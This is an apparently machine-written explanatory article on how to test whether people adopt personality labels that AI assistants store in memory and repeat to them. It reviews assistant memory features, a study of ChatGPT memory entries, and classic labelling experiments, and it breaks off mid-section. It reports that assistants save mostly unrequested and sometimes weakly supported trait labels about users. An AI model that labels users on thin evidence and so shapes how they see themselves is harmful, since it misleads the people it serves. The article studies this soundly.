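# How to test whether people adopt the trait labels an AI assistant gives them

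## What it would mean for a user to adopt an assistant's label

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep notes on their users and draw on those notes in later conversations. Some of the notes describe what a user is like, and the assistant may repeat these descriptions to the user. Psychologists have long studied what happens when one person tells another "you are generous" or "you are tidy". Whether people also come to see themselves the way an AI assistant describes them is a newer question. An experiment can answer it if the experimenter first defines what counts as adopting a label.

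Suppose a woman asks her assistant in March for a house-moving checklist and mentions that she wants to label every box a month ahead. The assistant saves "User is a planner" to its memory. In May she opens a new conversation and asks what to do with two free days in Lisbon. The assistant replies, "Since you're a planner, here is an hour-by-hour schedule." She had said nothing about how she spends her holidays, and she usually wanders without a plan.

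"You're a planner" is a trait label, a statement that a person has a lasting characteristic. The line in the assistant's memory is a stored trait, and it also becomes a voiced label once the assistant says it to the woman. A trait can be stored without being voiced, since the assistant could have given her the same schedule without explaining why. The question is whether hearing the label changes her self-concept, which is what she believes about her own characteristics.

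### How assistants come to store and voice traits

All three of the big assistants could produce an exchange like this one, though they store information differently and the companies keep changing their memory systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of items that the model saved during conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of the current system, a background process now reads many past chats and synthesizes them without the user having to ask. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the result as a broad summary that ChatGPT keeps updating and that users can read and correct. It calls the older list "legacy", though some users can still switch back to it.

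Claude used to summarize conversations after they ended, but it now saves separate topics while the user is still chatting, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Memory is on by default for individual plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists a user's "working style" among the things Claude remembers, and a label like "planner" would probably fall under that. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. Gemini also learns from past chats. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes a setting, on by default, that retains key details and preferences. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that past-chat memory had begun to reach free users everywhere except Europe.

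These systems also tell users what they have stored about them. In one of OpenAI's sample replies, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore and advises against the crowded food halls on the first night because "you dislike cramped solo seating". That is a preference, but it is close to a trait label such as "you're not a very social person". Yearly and monthly recaps go further. ChatGPT's recap of 2025 assigned each user an "archetype" based on how they had used it, along with awards such as "Creative Debugger", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts Personalized Year-in-Review ChatGPT Experience for Users*. It worked only for people who had their memory settings on, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*. Claude has a monthly recap, which Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* presents as a way to show users their patterns so that they can decide what to change. It includes observations on how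 a person delegates work to Claude and how they evaluate the results. Companies already give users descriptions of this kind, so an experiment on trait labels would build on an existing practice.

### What one study found in ChatGPT's memory

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the best study so far of what such a memory contains. It uses data that 80 regular ChatGPT users requested under European data-protection law and donated for research. Most of them were from the United States and western Europe, and nearly three quarters were men. The histories of 65 users contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. These entries come from the saved-item list that OpenAI now calls legacy, so the figures describe the older memory system.

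ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers calculated this by searching the user's message for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save", which appeared in only 84 cases. The search probably missed some requests, because the trigger words that the paper lists are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if it missed many, ChatGPT would still have created most entries without being asked. OpenAI has said that the old list depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. That is hard to reconcile with this result unless a plain remark counts as a strong cue. Sometimes it evidently did, since in a test on the app ChatGPT saved a preference after the message "I prefer work life balance".

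Psychological content appeared in 52% of the entries. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, sort entries into seven kinds of mental state, and they checked a sample of its answers by hand. Most of the psychological entries record what people want, so the 52% overstates how many entries tell users what they are like. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, intentions in 16%, emotions in 14% and beliefs in 11% (an entry could fall under several headings). Self-concept falls under beliefs, which appeared in about 6% of all 2,050 entries. Dash and colleagues place these results on a scale used in personality psychology, which runs from passing moods to broad traits, with goals and plans in between. The entries in ChatGPT's memory tended to fall toward the middle of the scale.

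Plain trait labels may therefore be much less common than the 52% suggests. The study doesn't show how much less common, because its scheme had no category for traits. GPT-4o was instructed to look for explicit mental states, and "User is organised" mentions none, so an entry like that could have been left out of the psychological group. An assistant could also store a goal but describe it to the user as a trait. For example, one entry in the study recorded that a user wanted to work on self-regulation. An assistant with that entry might well tell the user weeks later, "you're someone who struggles with self-control".

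The last headline figure is that 84% of the entries were grounded in what the user had said. This figure measures word overlap. On average, 84% of an entry's words also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memory entries written by ChatGPT itself. The overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. In a more demanding test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, when a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which GPT-4o judged weakly supported. Trait labels are probably more likely to be inferred, since people rarely announce their traits and the assistant has to generalize from a request or two. An experiment can therefore treat false and half-true labels as a normal part of what users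 might hear.

### A ladder of outcomes

If the assistant keeps calling the woman a planner through the summer, people might say "she took it on board", but they could mean several different things by that.

1. She remembers the label. Asked what the assistant has called her, she can say.
2. She accepts it. Asked whether "planner" is accurate, she agrees.
3. She rates herself differently. On a questionnaire about planning she scores higher than she would have without the label.
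4. She describes herself that way unprompted, for instance when a new colleague asks what she is like to work with.
5. She acts on it, and books the restaurant three weeks ahead.
6. She still does these things after the assistant has stopped saying it.

The outcomes are ordered by how much each would show, but people need not reach them in that order. For example, someone could forget that the assistant ever used the word and still have a changed view of herself.

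Acceptance means agreeing, when asked, that a label is accurate. It is the easiest outcome for researchers to measure and also the easiest to over-interpret. A woman who has kept colour-coded calendars since school will agree that she is a planner, even though the assistant has changed nothing. Another may agree because "planner" is vague enough to fit nearly anyone, or because contradicting a friendly assistant feels rude. Adoption is a stronger claim. It means that hearing the label shifted the user's self-concept toward it, and that the shift lasts outside the conversation.

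A changed self-rating or a new, unprompted self-description counts as adoption if the change shows up outside the chat and persists after the labelling ends. Remembering or accepting the label isn't enough. Either change must also be compared with what happens among people who weren't given that label, because people's answers drift for many reasons. For example, an invented eight-week experiment, the planner trial, randomly assigns users to three groups, called arms. The assistant calls users in one arm planners, calls those in another improvisers, and gives the third arm no label. If self-ratings of planning rise equally in all three arms, the labels didn't cause the rise. If they rise only among the people called planners, the label probably had an effect, but it may have been a demand effect, a change in people's answers or behaviour caused by their guess about how they're supposed to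 respond to the study or the assistant.

Behaviour can be evidence that someone has adopted a label. Robert Kraut's 1973 charity experiment, for example, measured how much people gave after a canvasser had labelled them. With an assistant, behaviour can't establish adoption by itself, because the stored trait changes the assistant's replies as well as the woman's picture of herself. If the assistant gives her a schedule every time she asks a question, she will follow more schedules, and she may still think of herself as easygoing. Acting on the label supports a finding of adoption when her self-concept has changed too.

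The change should outlast the label, because an experimenter who measures only while the assistant is still using the label can't tell a new self-concept from a familiar phrase that comes easily to mind. Measurements taken during the eight weeks are therefore best treated as provisional. This rule is strict, since in ordinary use an assistant with a persistent memory could go on calling someone a "planner" for years, and an effect that needs constant repetition would then be just as real in the user's life as one that doesn't.

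### What three theories lead one to expect

Three bodies of theory bear on whether anyone would adopt a label to that degree. They have different starting points but disagree less than one might expect.

The social psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people often learn about themselves as an observer would, by drawing conclusions from their own behaviour. Greenwald (1975), comparing it with cognitive dissonance theory, cites the condition that people rely on their behaviour only to the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Someone whose existing view is fresh in mind should therefore change less. Dissonance theory implies the reverse, because it says people shift their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency. A trait label is another party's statement rather than the user's own conduct, so Bem's theory applies to it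 only if we also assume that the user takes "you're a planner" as a fair summary of her past behaviour. Months of stored chats make that assumption fairly plausible.

William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when the self-view is unflattering. They welcome feedback that fits their self-view and resist feedback that doesn't, including praise they find excessive. Swann expected this mainly when the self-view is firm, the relationship is lasting and the matter is of some consequence. Persistent memory arguably makes a user's relationship with a chatbot more like a lasting one, since a mistaken label will come up again in later conversations. Swann also thought that people first form their self-views by watching how others treat them, according to Simply Psychology's *Self-Verification Theory*.

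The philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished classifications of people, such as psychiatric diagnoses, from classifications of rocks. People can learn how others have classified them and change in response, so that the classification no longer describes them and someone has to revise it. He called this a looping effect. Hacking wrote about whole categories and the institutions behind them, so applying the idea to one user and one memory entry is an extension. The extension is natural because an assistant that keeps rewriting its memory from recent chats automatically revises the entry when the user changes in response to it.

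The predictions depend on how the label fits the way the user already sees herself. Here, a label is true if it matches both her view of herself and her behavior, false if it contradicts both, and ambiguous if she has mixed evidence about the trait or has never thought about it.

When a label is true, self-perception and self-verification both predict that the user will readily accept it and that her self-rating will change little, because she already had the evidence and the assistant has confirmed what she thought. At most, she becomes more certain. A looping account predicts some entrenchment. For example, a user who is told that she is a planner asks for more schedules, her chats include more planning, and the next version of the memory describes her in stronger terms.

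A false label separates the two psychological theories more clearly. On Bem's account, a person with strong internal cues doesn't rely on the assistant's summary, so the label should have little effect. Swann's theory predicts active resistance, so she should argue or improvise more to show that the label is wrong. She may also correct the entry in the memory settings, which both ChatGPT and Claude allow, and an experimenter could observe this directly instead of relying only on questionnaires. On the looping account, the mismatch shouldn't last, since either she grows into the label or her objections lead the assistant to rewrite it. That prediction fits many outcomes, but it would be undermined if she kept improvising and the assistant's memory still listed her as a planner.

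In an intermediate case, the label fits a person's conduct but contradicts her self-view. For example, an assistant might call someone a planner because she often asks for packing lists, though she thinks of herself as spontaneous. Bem's theory suggests she might adopt the label if she holds her self-view weakly, while Swann's predicts she will resist it if she holds her self-view firmly. An experimenter would therefore need to know how sure people are of their self-view, as well as what it is.

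All three accounts allow for adoption when the label is ambiguous. Bem expects people to look to outside evidence when internal cues are weak, as they are here. The user's self-view isn't yet firm enough to defend, so by Swann's account of how self-views form, the assistant's treatment of her could help create one. The loop can also still shape both her self-view and the assistant's memory of what sort of planner she is. Adoption is therefore most likely with ambiguous labels, but finding it there would do little to show which theory explains it. "Planner" suits the trial partly because it is ambiguous for most people, who plan some things and improvise others.

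A test of the looping prediction must also account for entries that grow stronger while the person stays the same. In Dash and colleagues' data, the average word overlap rose from 70% to 84% when entries from a user's other conversations were counted as part of the history, and they suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. An assistant might write "planner" in March and "meticulous planner" in June largely because of its own earlier note. To show a loop in Hacking's sense, an experiment would have to track the stored trait and the user's self-concept separately, and find that the person changed after the first version of the entry and before the second.

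## What earlier labelling and false-feedback experiments did

Psychologists gave people trait labels in experiments decades before AI assistants existed. The results do not prove that people become what others call them, although some textbooks present them that way. Many of the researchers measured what people did, or how they described themselves soon afterwards, without establishing that a lasting change in self-concept was the cause. Their designs are still the best guide to what an experiment on assistants should copy and avoid.

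### Labels that changed what people did

In *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, Kraut (1973) reported a door-to-door experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that is probably the most similar to the planner trial. He was testing the claim, from the sociology of deviance, that people whom others treat as deviant come to see themselves that way and act accordingly. For ethical reasons, he called people uncharitable rather than using the labels that sociologists usually study.

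About 500 women first received appeals by post from three health charities. Kraut expected nearly all of them to ignore the letters, so that everyone would have a recent experience of not giving. One to three weeks later, a canvasser for the Heart Association asked for a contribution at the door, without knowing which group the person would be in. If the person gave, the canvasser followed a random assignment and either handed over a health leaflet alone or added, "You are a generous person." If the person refused, the canvasser either handed over the leaflet alone or said she was giving it even to "people like you who are uncharitable". Both labels came with a card that repeated the message.

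After another week or two, a different canvasser, who did not know who had heard a label, came to collect donations for multiple sclerosis. The main outcome was the amount people gave.

| Response to first canvasser | Label | Lost before second visit | People analysed | Average later gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave | "Generous" | 38% | 37 | $0.70 |
| Gave | None | 17% | 62 | $0.41 |
| Refused | "Uncharitable" | 18% | 27 | $0.23 |
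| Refused | None | 18% | 27 | $0.33 |

The generous label seems to have made donors more likely to give again. Among those who heard it, 62% did, compared with 47% of the other donors. The difference between the two groups of refusers was not statistically significant on its own. Kraut thought that people might have rejected an insulting label, or that refusers already gave so little that they couldn't give much less.

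There are two statistical reasons for caution. The second canvasser couldn't reach 52 of the 205 people whom the first had assigned to a group, and the losses were much heavier among donors who had heard the label. Kraut assumed that being out, or letting someone else answer the door, was unrelated to the label. If some of the praised donors were avoiding a second collector, the ones who opened the door would have been the more willing givers, and their average donation would have been higher even if the label had changed nobody. Kraut also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. His test of the whole idea, that labels raise giving among donors and lower it among refusers, reached p < 0.05 this way, but a two-tailed test gives about 0.06. The result for donors alone is somewhat stronger, but it is the one that the uneven losses affect.

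Kraut also considered whether the label had worked as a reward or a punishment. The second canvasser presented himself to half the households as a committed volunteer and to the rest as someone whose office had sent him. If labelled people had become more sensitive to approval, his apparent commitment should have increased their donations more than it increased those of unlabelled people. He collected more when he seemed committed ($0.54 on average against $0.34), but the difference was about the same for labelled and unlabelled people. Kraut conceded that this part of the design might not have varied the threat of disapproval as he intended.

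His other explanation is a bigger problem for studying adoption, because the canvasser's opinion plays little part in it. Among people who heard no label, the amount they gave the first canvasser hardly predicted what they gave the second. Perhaps people rarely draw conclusions about themselves from a small donation, and an unusual remark at the door made them notice what they had done. They might then have formed a view of themselves from their own behaviour, as Bem's theory would suggest. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the control group heard no comment. A telephone survey reached only 88 of the 153 people. It gave some evidence against the idea that praised donors had simply warmed to charity collectors, since they remembered the first canvasser as more pleasant, but not the second. The telephone caller apologized to anyone who mentioned the insult but didn't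 debrief them.

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to get fifth graders to stop littering and to clean up after others. One group repeatedly heard that they were neat and tidy, another repeatedly heard that they should be, and a third got no treatment. The label changed behaviour considerably more than the exhortation did. According to Macmillan's textbook caption *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, the researchers measured how much the children used the wastebasket and tested them again several weeks later.

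A second study tested labelling in mathematics with second graders. Telling children that they had the ability or the motivation to do well worked better than persuasion or no treatment. However, a group whose teachers rewarded problem-solving also did well, so encouragement may account for part of the effect. Miller and colleagues suggested that "you should be tidy" implies that the child is not tidy now, which is a criticism, while "you are tidy" hides the speaker's wish to persuade. This is a good explanation of why labels beat exhortation, but it also means that the two groups differed in how much criticism they heard as well as in whether they heard a label. Children who were repeatedly told they were tidy could probably also guess how the adults wanted them to behave.

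The labelling literature also includes a prominent failure to replicate. Shortly before an election, Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011) asked some people survey questions about whether they would "be a voter" and others about whether they would "vote", then checked who had turned out. The noun is a weak label, since it only invites people to think of voting as part of who they are. Turnout was clearly higher among people who had read the noun. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) tried the same contrast by telephone on a much larger sample before primary elections and found no advantage for the noun. Bryan's group objected that calls about low-key primaries did not recreate the original conditions. They may be right, but an effect that disappears between a general election and a primary is a poor basis for predicting what happens in an everyday conversation with an AI assistant. The original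 effect was also surprisingly large for a one-word change.

### Labels that people never heard

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, studied the human equivalent of a trait that an assistant stores but never mentions. They recruited 108 male students in groups of three strangers and made one man in each group the target. The target and his first opponent sat in adjacent rooms and competed on reaction time. They took turns controlling a "noise weapon" that played sound through the other man's headphones at a level from 1 (inoffensive) to 6 (irritating but not painful).

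Before the match, the opponent read a questionnaire that he believed the target had filled in. The experimenters had written it themselves, in two versions. In one, the target loved contact sports and described himself as cruel and competitive. In the other, he enjoyed sailing and writing poetry and described himself as kind. The target did not know about either version.

Of the opponents who expected a hostile man, 61% set the noise in the upper half of the range on average, compared with 28% of those who expected a gentle one. The targets, in turn, averaged about 4.0 on the noise scale if their opponent thought them hostile and 3.1 if he didn't. Opponents who had expected hostility then rated the targets as more aggressive, although their own noise had helped to produce the behaviour. Snyder and Swann called this behavioural confirmation, in which one person acts on a belief about another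 and so brings about behaviour that fits it.

Each target then played a second man, who had read nothing about him. The experimenters had encouraged a random half of the targets to see their choice of noise as a sign of the type of person they were, and the other half to see it as a response to how their opponent played. Hostility reliably carried over only in the first group, where men with the hostile label averaged 4.30 against the new opponent and those with the gentle label averaged 2.70. In the second group, the averages were 3.35 and 3.77, which did not differ reliably. The targets had first use of the noise in the new match, and the carry-over appeared in that opening block, before the new opponent could provoke them.

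Snyder and Swann wrote that these targets "had become truly hostile persons", which goes well beyond their data. There were nine targets in each combination of conditions, and the second match took place during the same visit. The researchers didn't check how the targets explained their own behaviour, because they feared that more questions would expose the manipulation. A man who has just heard that his play reveals his character may keep playing the same way to seem consistent.

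Still, the result suggests that storing a trait and telling the user about it might have different effects. A user who attributes her schedules to the assistant's habits has no reason to change her view of herself. When the assistant says "since you're a planner", it attributes them to her personality, and that kind of explanation made hostility carry over in the experiment.

People's beliefs about someone also affect the questions they ask that person. In four studies reported in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) asked some women to find out whether a stranger was an extravert and others to find out whether she was an introvert, and let them choose the interview questions. The women tended to pick questions that would bring out evidence for the trait they had been asked about.

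Fazio, Effrein and Falender (1981) asked participants questions that drew mainly on either introverted or extraverted episodes in their lives. Afterwards, participants rated themselves more in the direction of the questions, and their social behaviour shifted the same way, even though nobody had told them what they were like. A follow-up experiment added a conversation with an actor who behaved like an introvert or an extravert. The questions still affected self-ratings after the conversation, although the actor's manner also made a difference.

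This probably happens because almost everyone has some evidence for both traits, and a leading question prompts them to recall only one side of it. Most people also try to answer a question rather than dispute its premise. If an assistant asks a user how far ahead she likes to book, for example, the question presupposes that she books ahead. Such questions can therefore be part of the treatment even if the assistant never states the label. Research questionnaires could have a similar effect, which is one reason to give every arm the same ones.

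### Descriptions that nearly everyone accepts

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, showed that people's agreement with a description of themselves is poor evidence that it is accurate. A nightclub graphologist had told him that handwriting analysis must be scientific because clients confirmed the readings, and Forer decided to show his introductory psychology class what was wrong with that argument. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, ambitions and personal characteristics, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book.

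Thirty-four students rated the sketch 4 or 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reports a mean rating of 4.3. On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and 34 agreed that they were independent thinkers who did not accept others' statements without satisfactory proof. They were less sure about statements with more content, and only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic.

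Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, which Paul Meehl named in 1956 after the showman P. T. Barnum. Forer's class had no control group, but he didn't need one to show that people would accept a description that had nothing to do with them. He didn't test whether anyone came to see themselves differently, so he demonstrated acceptance but none of the higher outcomes on the ladder.

People accept false personality feedback more readily in some settings than in others. Hunt and Biggs (2011), in *Gullibility and Psychometrics*, concluded that employees may be less ready to accept false personality descriptions than researchers often report. In another experiment, people rated false feedback as less accurate than genuine feedback only when they sat in front of a mirror, which directs attention to oneself. A user skimming a chatbot's reply for a restaurant tip is probably more like the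 participants without a mirror.

Three weeks later, Forer told the students that he had erased the names from their rating sheets and asked them to write down their ratings from memory. By then they knew about the trick. Of the 32 students present, 16 had originally given the sketch a 5, but only 8 remembered doing so, and nobody remembered giving a higher rating than they had. Forer thought their memories had changed to protect their self-esteem, but some may have been unwilling to admit how impressed they had been. Either way, a researcher who wants to know whether a user accepted a label has to ask before explaining the experiment.

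### Feedback from tests, machines and adverts

In more recent experiments, the false description often comes from a test score or a computer, which is closer to getting a label from an AI assistant. In two preregistered experiments reported in *Misinformation Alters Personality Assessment Scores*, Shapland and Pezdek (2023) gave people a personality questionnaire, then showed them feedback that presented some of their answers as higher or lower than they had been. Participants retook the questionnaire 48 hours after the feedback.

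In the first experiment reported in Shapland's dissertation (2023), scores on a standard anxiety scale rose or fell in line with the feedback. The second measured positive and negative feelings. Positive scores also moved in both directions, but negative scores fell when the feedback suggested fewer negative feelings and didn't rise when it suggested more. Flattering feedback had the larger effect in both experiments. That fits Kraut's finding that the compliment had more effect than the insult, and it counts somewhat against Swann's claim that people resist praise that doesn't match their self-view.

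These participants may not have changed their minds about themselves. The anxiety scale asks people how they generally feel and also how they feel right now. False information about a past mood has no obvious bearing on the current one, yet Shapland found no significant difference in how much the two kinds of rating changed. This may be because participants remembered the altered numbers as their own and tried to answer consistently.

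People can miss such alterations. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to reverse some of the answers participants had just given on a paper survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two changes, and many of them then argued for the opposite of what they had originally said.

*Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* describes a similar test and retest, designed to keep social pressure low. Eighty people rated their everyday symptoms, received feedback from a bogus computer program, and rated the symptoms again. The program reported four of each person's ratings accurately as controls, so researchers could check whether the false feedback changed only the ratings it misreported. The planner trial uses an untouched trait as a similar control. Researchers measure this trait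 in everyone but never label it.

In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2022) convinced 59 people that a machine could read their minds. According to Futurism, the machine consisted of a sham brain scanner and an EEG system, supposedly linked by AI. It first appeared to work out participants' preferences and detect their errors. It then gave them random positive or negative feedback about their brain's deep-seated attitude to charity.

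Around 80% of participants in both groups came up with reasons why the feedback made sense, and their stated attitudes shifted in its direction, but their donations did not. This is roughly the reverse of Kraut's result, where giving changed and the effect on self-concept is unknown. The participants may have changed what they said without changing what they thought, or the sample of 59 may have been too small to detect a modest difference in donations.

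According to Futurism, no participant voiced suspicion about the machine, but some may have had doubts they didn't share. In two other experiments, an accomplice told participants about the study beforehand, and none of them admitted it when the researchers asked at the end. Olson (2020) recommends making a deception believable by combining many small devices, such as fake mistakes, instead of using a single cover story. An experiment with a real assistant needs much less deception, because users already know that it remembers things about them.

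False feedback can also be presented as an algorithm's inference from ordinary data. In *No Differential Effects of Neural and Psychological Explanations of Psychopathy*, participants watched a video about an algorithm that infers personal characteristics from Facebook likes, then submitted links to their own profiles. The researchers did not analyse the profiles. They told each participant, at random, that their "moral alarm" was about 20% stronger or weaker than average. The story was believable because such tools existed, and participants got a link to a real one at the end.

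*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports the experiments that most closely match an assistant's inference about a user. They tested adverts that companies target at people because of what they have searched for or bought. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, people in one experiment felt more environmentally conscious after receiving a targeted advert for a "green" product. No advert told them they were. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers compare such an advert to a marketer telling someone what she cares about. They also cite the finding that donors were more likely to give again if a canvasser had called them charitable.

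Across four studies, Summers and colleagues found that when people knew an advert reflected their own online behaviour, their self-perceptions moved toward the label it implied, and their purchase intentions and related behaviour changed accordingly. This happened only when the targeting was at least moderately accurate. Adverts without personal targeting, or aimed at a demographic group, did not change how people saw themselves. This comparison is useful because it can hold the content of the message constant while varying where people think it came from.

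The experiments with random feedback are consistent with that last condition, because in all three cases people had some reason to find the label believable. Shapland and Pezdek distorted people's real answers, and Olson and colleagues first built up trust in their machine. An assistant can usually offer a reason too, because it can point to months of conversations.

### What the planner trial can take from them

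Taken together, these experiments suggest several rules for the planner trial.

- Find out what people are like before assigning the labels. Kraut's canvasser knew who had given before she followed the random assignment, so he could compare donors with donors. The planner trial should measure planning at the start for the same reason.
- Whoever collects the outcome shouldn't know the arm, as Kraut's second canvasser didn't. An assistant with the stored trait in its memory can't meet this condition, so it shouldn't be the one to ask the final questions.
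- Count how many people leave each arm. Kraut's uneven losses show that a label as mild as "generous" might influence who stays, and the analysis has to allow for it.
- Give the comparison arm something equally pleasant to hear. In Miller and colleagues' first study, praise and labelling went together. "Improviser" is about as flattering as "planner", so a difference between those two arms is harder to put down to a compliment.
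- Don't treat agreement as success. After Forer, one should expect many people to accept "planner" and many to accept "improviser".
- Treat storing a label and voicing it as separate steps. Snyder and Swann's targets changed their behaviour without hearing a label, and the change outlasted the first match only when they had a reason to see it as part of their character.
- Tell users in every labelled arm the same thing about where the label came from, since the effect that Summers and colleagues found depended on people seeing the advert as an inference from their own behaviour.
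- At the retest, include some questions that participants haven't seen before. Shapland and Pezdek used the same questionnaire twice, which leaves open whether people were describing themselves or repeating what they thought they had said.
- Measure behaviour as well as self-ratings. Olson and colleagues would have reported a cleaner success if they had left out the donations, and a less informative one.
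- Expect a small effect and plan to repeat the experiment. The dispute over "be a voter" began with a large effect in modest samples, and the much bigger test that followed did not find it.

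## Choosing what to randomize and what to compare

The planner trial follows these rules. For eight weeks, adults use a chat assistant run by the researchers for help with everyday tasks such as trips, meals and errands. Before they start, everyone rates themselves on planning and several other traits. The researchers then randomly assign each person to the planner, improviser or no-label arm. In the first two arms, the researchers write the assigned trait into the assistant's memory, a step called injection, so that the assistant uses the word from time to time. The labels stop at the end of week 8, and participants rate themselves again at week 12 to show whether any change has lasted.

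Researchers can randomize users in this way even on a commercial service. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment in which the chatbot company Agnes AI randomly assigned 9,586 new users to either a sociable chatbot persona or a less expressive one, using written instructions that shaped every reply. The personas differed in tone, vocabulary, handling of conflict and two other respects, so any of these could have caused a difference between the groups. The arms of the planner trial should differ in far fewer ways.

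### The causal question

Each participant has three possible self-ratings at week 12. Write Yᵢ(planner) for the rating that person *i* would give if the assistant had called her a planner, Yᵢ(improviser) for the rating after the opposite label, and Yᵢ(none) for the rating after no label. These are called potential outcomes. The effect of hearing one label instead of the other is

Yᵢ(planner) − Yᵢ(improviser).

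Nobody can observe the effect on a single person, because each person is in only one arm. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average at the start, so the difference between their mean ratings estimates the average effect. For example, if the planner arm averages 4.9 on a seven-point scale and the improviser arm averages 4.4, the estimate is 0.5 points.

Labeling everyone a planner and comparing their ratings before and after couldn't separate the label's effect from ordinary drift in people's answers, although it would be simpler.

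### Why opposite labels are better than a label and silence

Economists face the same choice when they give people information to see how it changes their beliefs. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, distinguishes active-control designs, in which the two groups receive different information, from passive-control designs, in which one group receives none. Comparing people labeled "planner" with people labeled "improviser" uses an active control, and comparing them with people given no label uses a passive one.

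Experiments on labels have often used passive controls. In the first experiment of *Self‐concept clarity and responsiveness to false feedback* (2007), students took a bogus personality test. Some received a sheet with "Helpful" circled in red and two paragraphs describing them as pleasant, empathic and trusting, while the others went straight on to the next questionnaire. On the way out, each student passed a woman who dropped a stack of pamphlets. Among students who already had a clear idea of how helpful they were, those who had received the sheet were more likely to help her. The word "helpful" may have caused this, but so might the compliment, the personal attention or a good mood from reading the sheet.

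Giving the two arms opposite labels deals with this problem because both arms receive a compliment. Suppose that a compliment raises people's ratings of all their good qualities, including planning, by *f*. The meaning of "planner" raises the planning rating by a further *p*, and the meaning of "improviser" lowers it by *m*. Comparing "planner" with no label gives *f* + *p*, which could be positive even if *p* were zero. Comparing the two labels gives (*f* + *p*) − (*f* − *m*) = *p* + *m*, so the effect of the compliment cancels out. The effects of attention and mood also cancel out if they are equal in both arms.

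Opposite labels also make the result depend less on who signs up. In Balla-Elliott's model, people move a fraction α of the way from their earlier belief toward what they are told:

new belief = old belief + α × (information − old belief).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that "planner" works like a rating of 6, "improviser" like a rating of 2, and α is 0.1.

| Rating before | After "planner" | After "improviser" | "Planner" minus no label | "Planner" minus "improviser" |
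|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With a passive control, the label would look weak in a sample of fairly organized people because it would tell them little new. The difference between opposite labels is the same in both rows. The real case will be less simple than this example, because Balla-Elliott restricts this part of his analysis to numerical information and "planner" has no number attached. If people resist labels that contradict their self-view, as Swann expected, α would also shrink as the label got further from the old belief.

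The third arm is still worth including. A difference of 0.5 between the labels could mean that "planner" raised ratings by 0.5 and "improviser" did nothing, or that "improviser" lowered them by 0.5 and "planner" did nothing. Researchers need the no-label arm to tell these apart. It also reflects the choice a company has, which is whether its assistant should tell users what they are like at all. But comparing a label with no label measures the effect of the whole experience of being labelled, including the compliment.

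### Matching the two labels

The compliments cancel out only if they are about equally large. The researchers can't reliably correct for a mismatch afterwards, because psychologists disagree about which way it would bias the result. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer (2024), in *Exploring Asymmetries in Self-Concept Change After Discrepant Feedback*, report that most earlier studies found larger changes in self-concept after positive than after negative feedback. Their own four studies, with 1,438 participants in total, found the opposite.

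The researchers should therefore pretest the labels on people who resemble the participants but won't take part. García‐Arch, Sabio‐Albert and Fuentemilla (2025) did this with 120 adjectives in *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept*. They asked 82 students how positive and how familiar each adjective was, and whether a listener could detect the trait from a six-minute recording of someone describing themselves. They kept 96 of the adjectives. For the planner trial, the last question would be whether an assistant could plausibly detect the trait from someone's chats.

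Pretesters should rate the whole sentence the assistant will say, since "you're an improviser" may sound worse than "you're good at improvising". It makes sense to try several versions of each label and keep the pair with the closest average ratings. Researchers should also look at the spread of the ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. If accountants prefer "planner" and musicians prefer "improviser", the two labels could tie overall while flattering different people.

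People may also infer other traits from a label. "Planner" might suggest "reliable" or "uptight", and "improviser" might suggest "creative" or "careless". *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) discusses this problem in survey experiments, where telling people a candidate's race may also change what they assume about the candidate's party. Pretest participants can list what else they would assume about someone with each label, and the trial can then measure the traits they list most often. These associations are part of what the label means to people, so they don't invalidate the comparison, but they do affect how to describe the result.

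### Saying the label and acting on it

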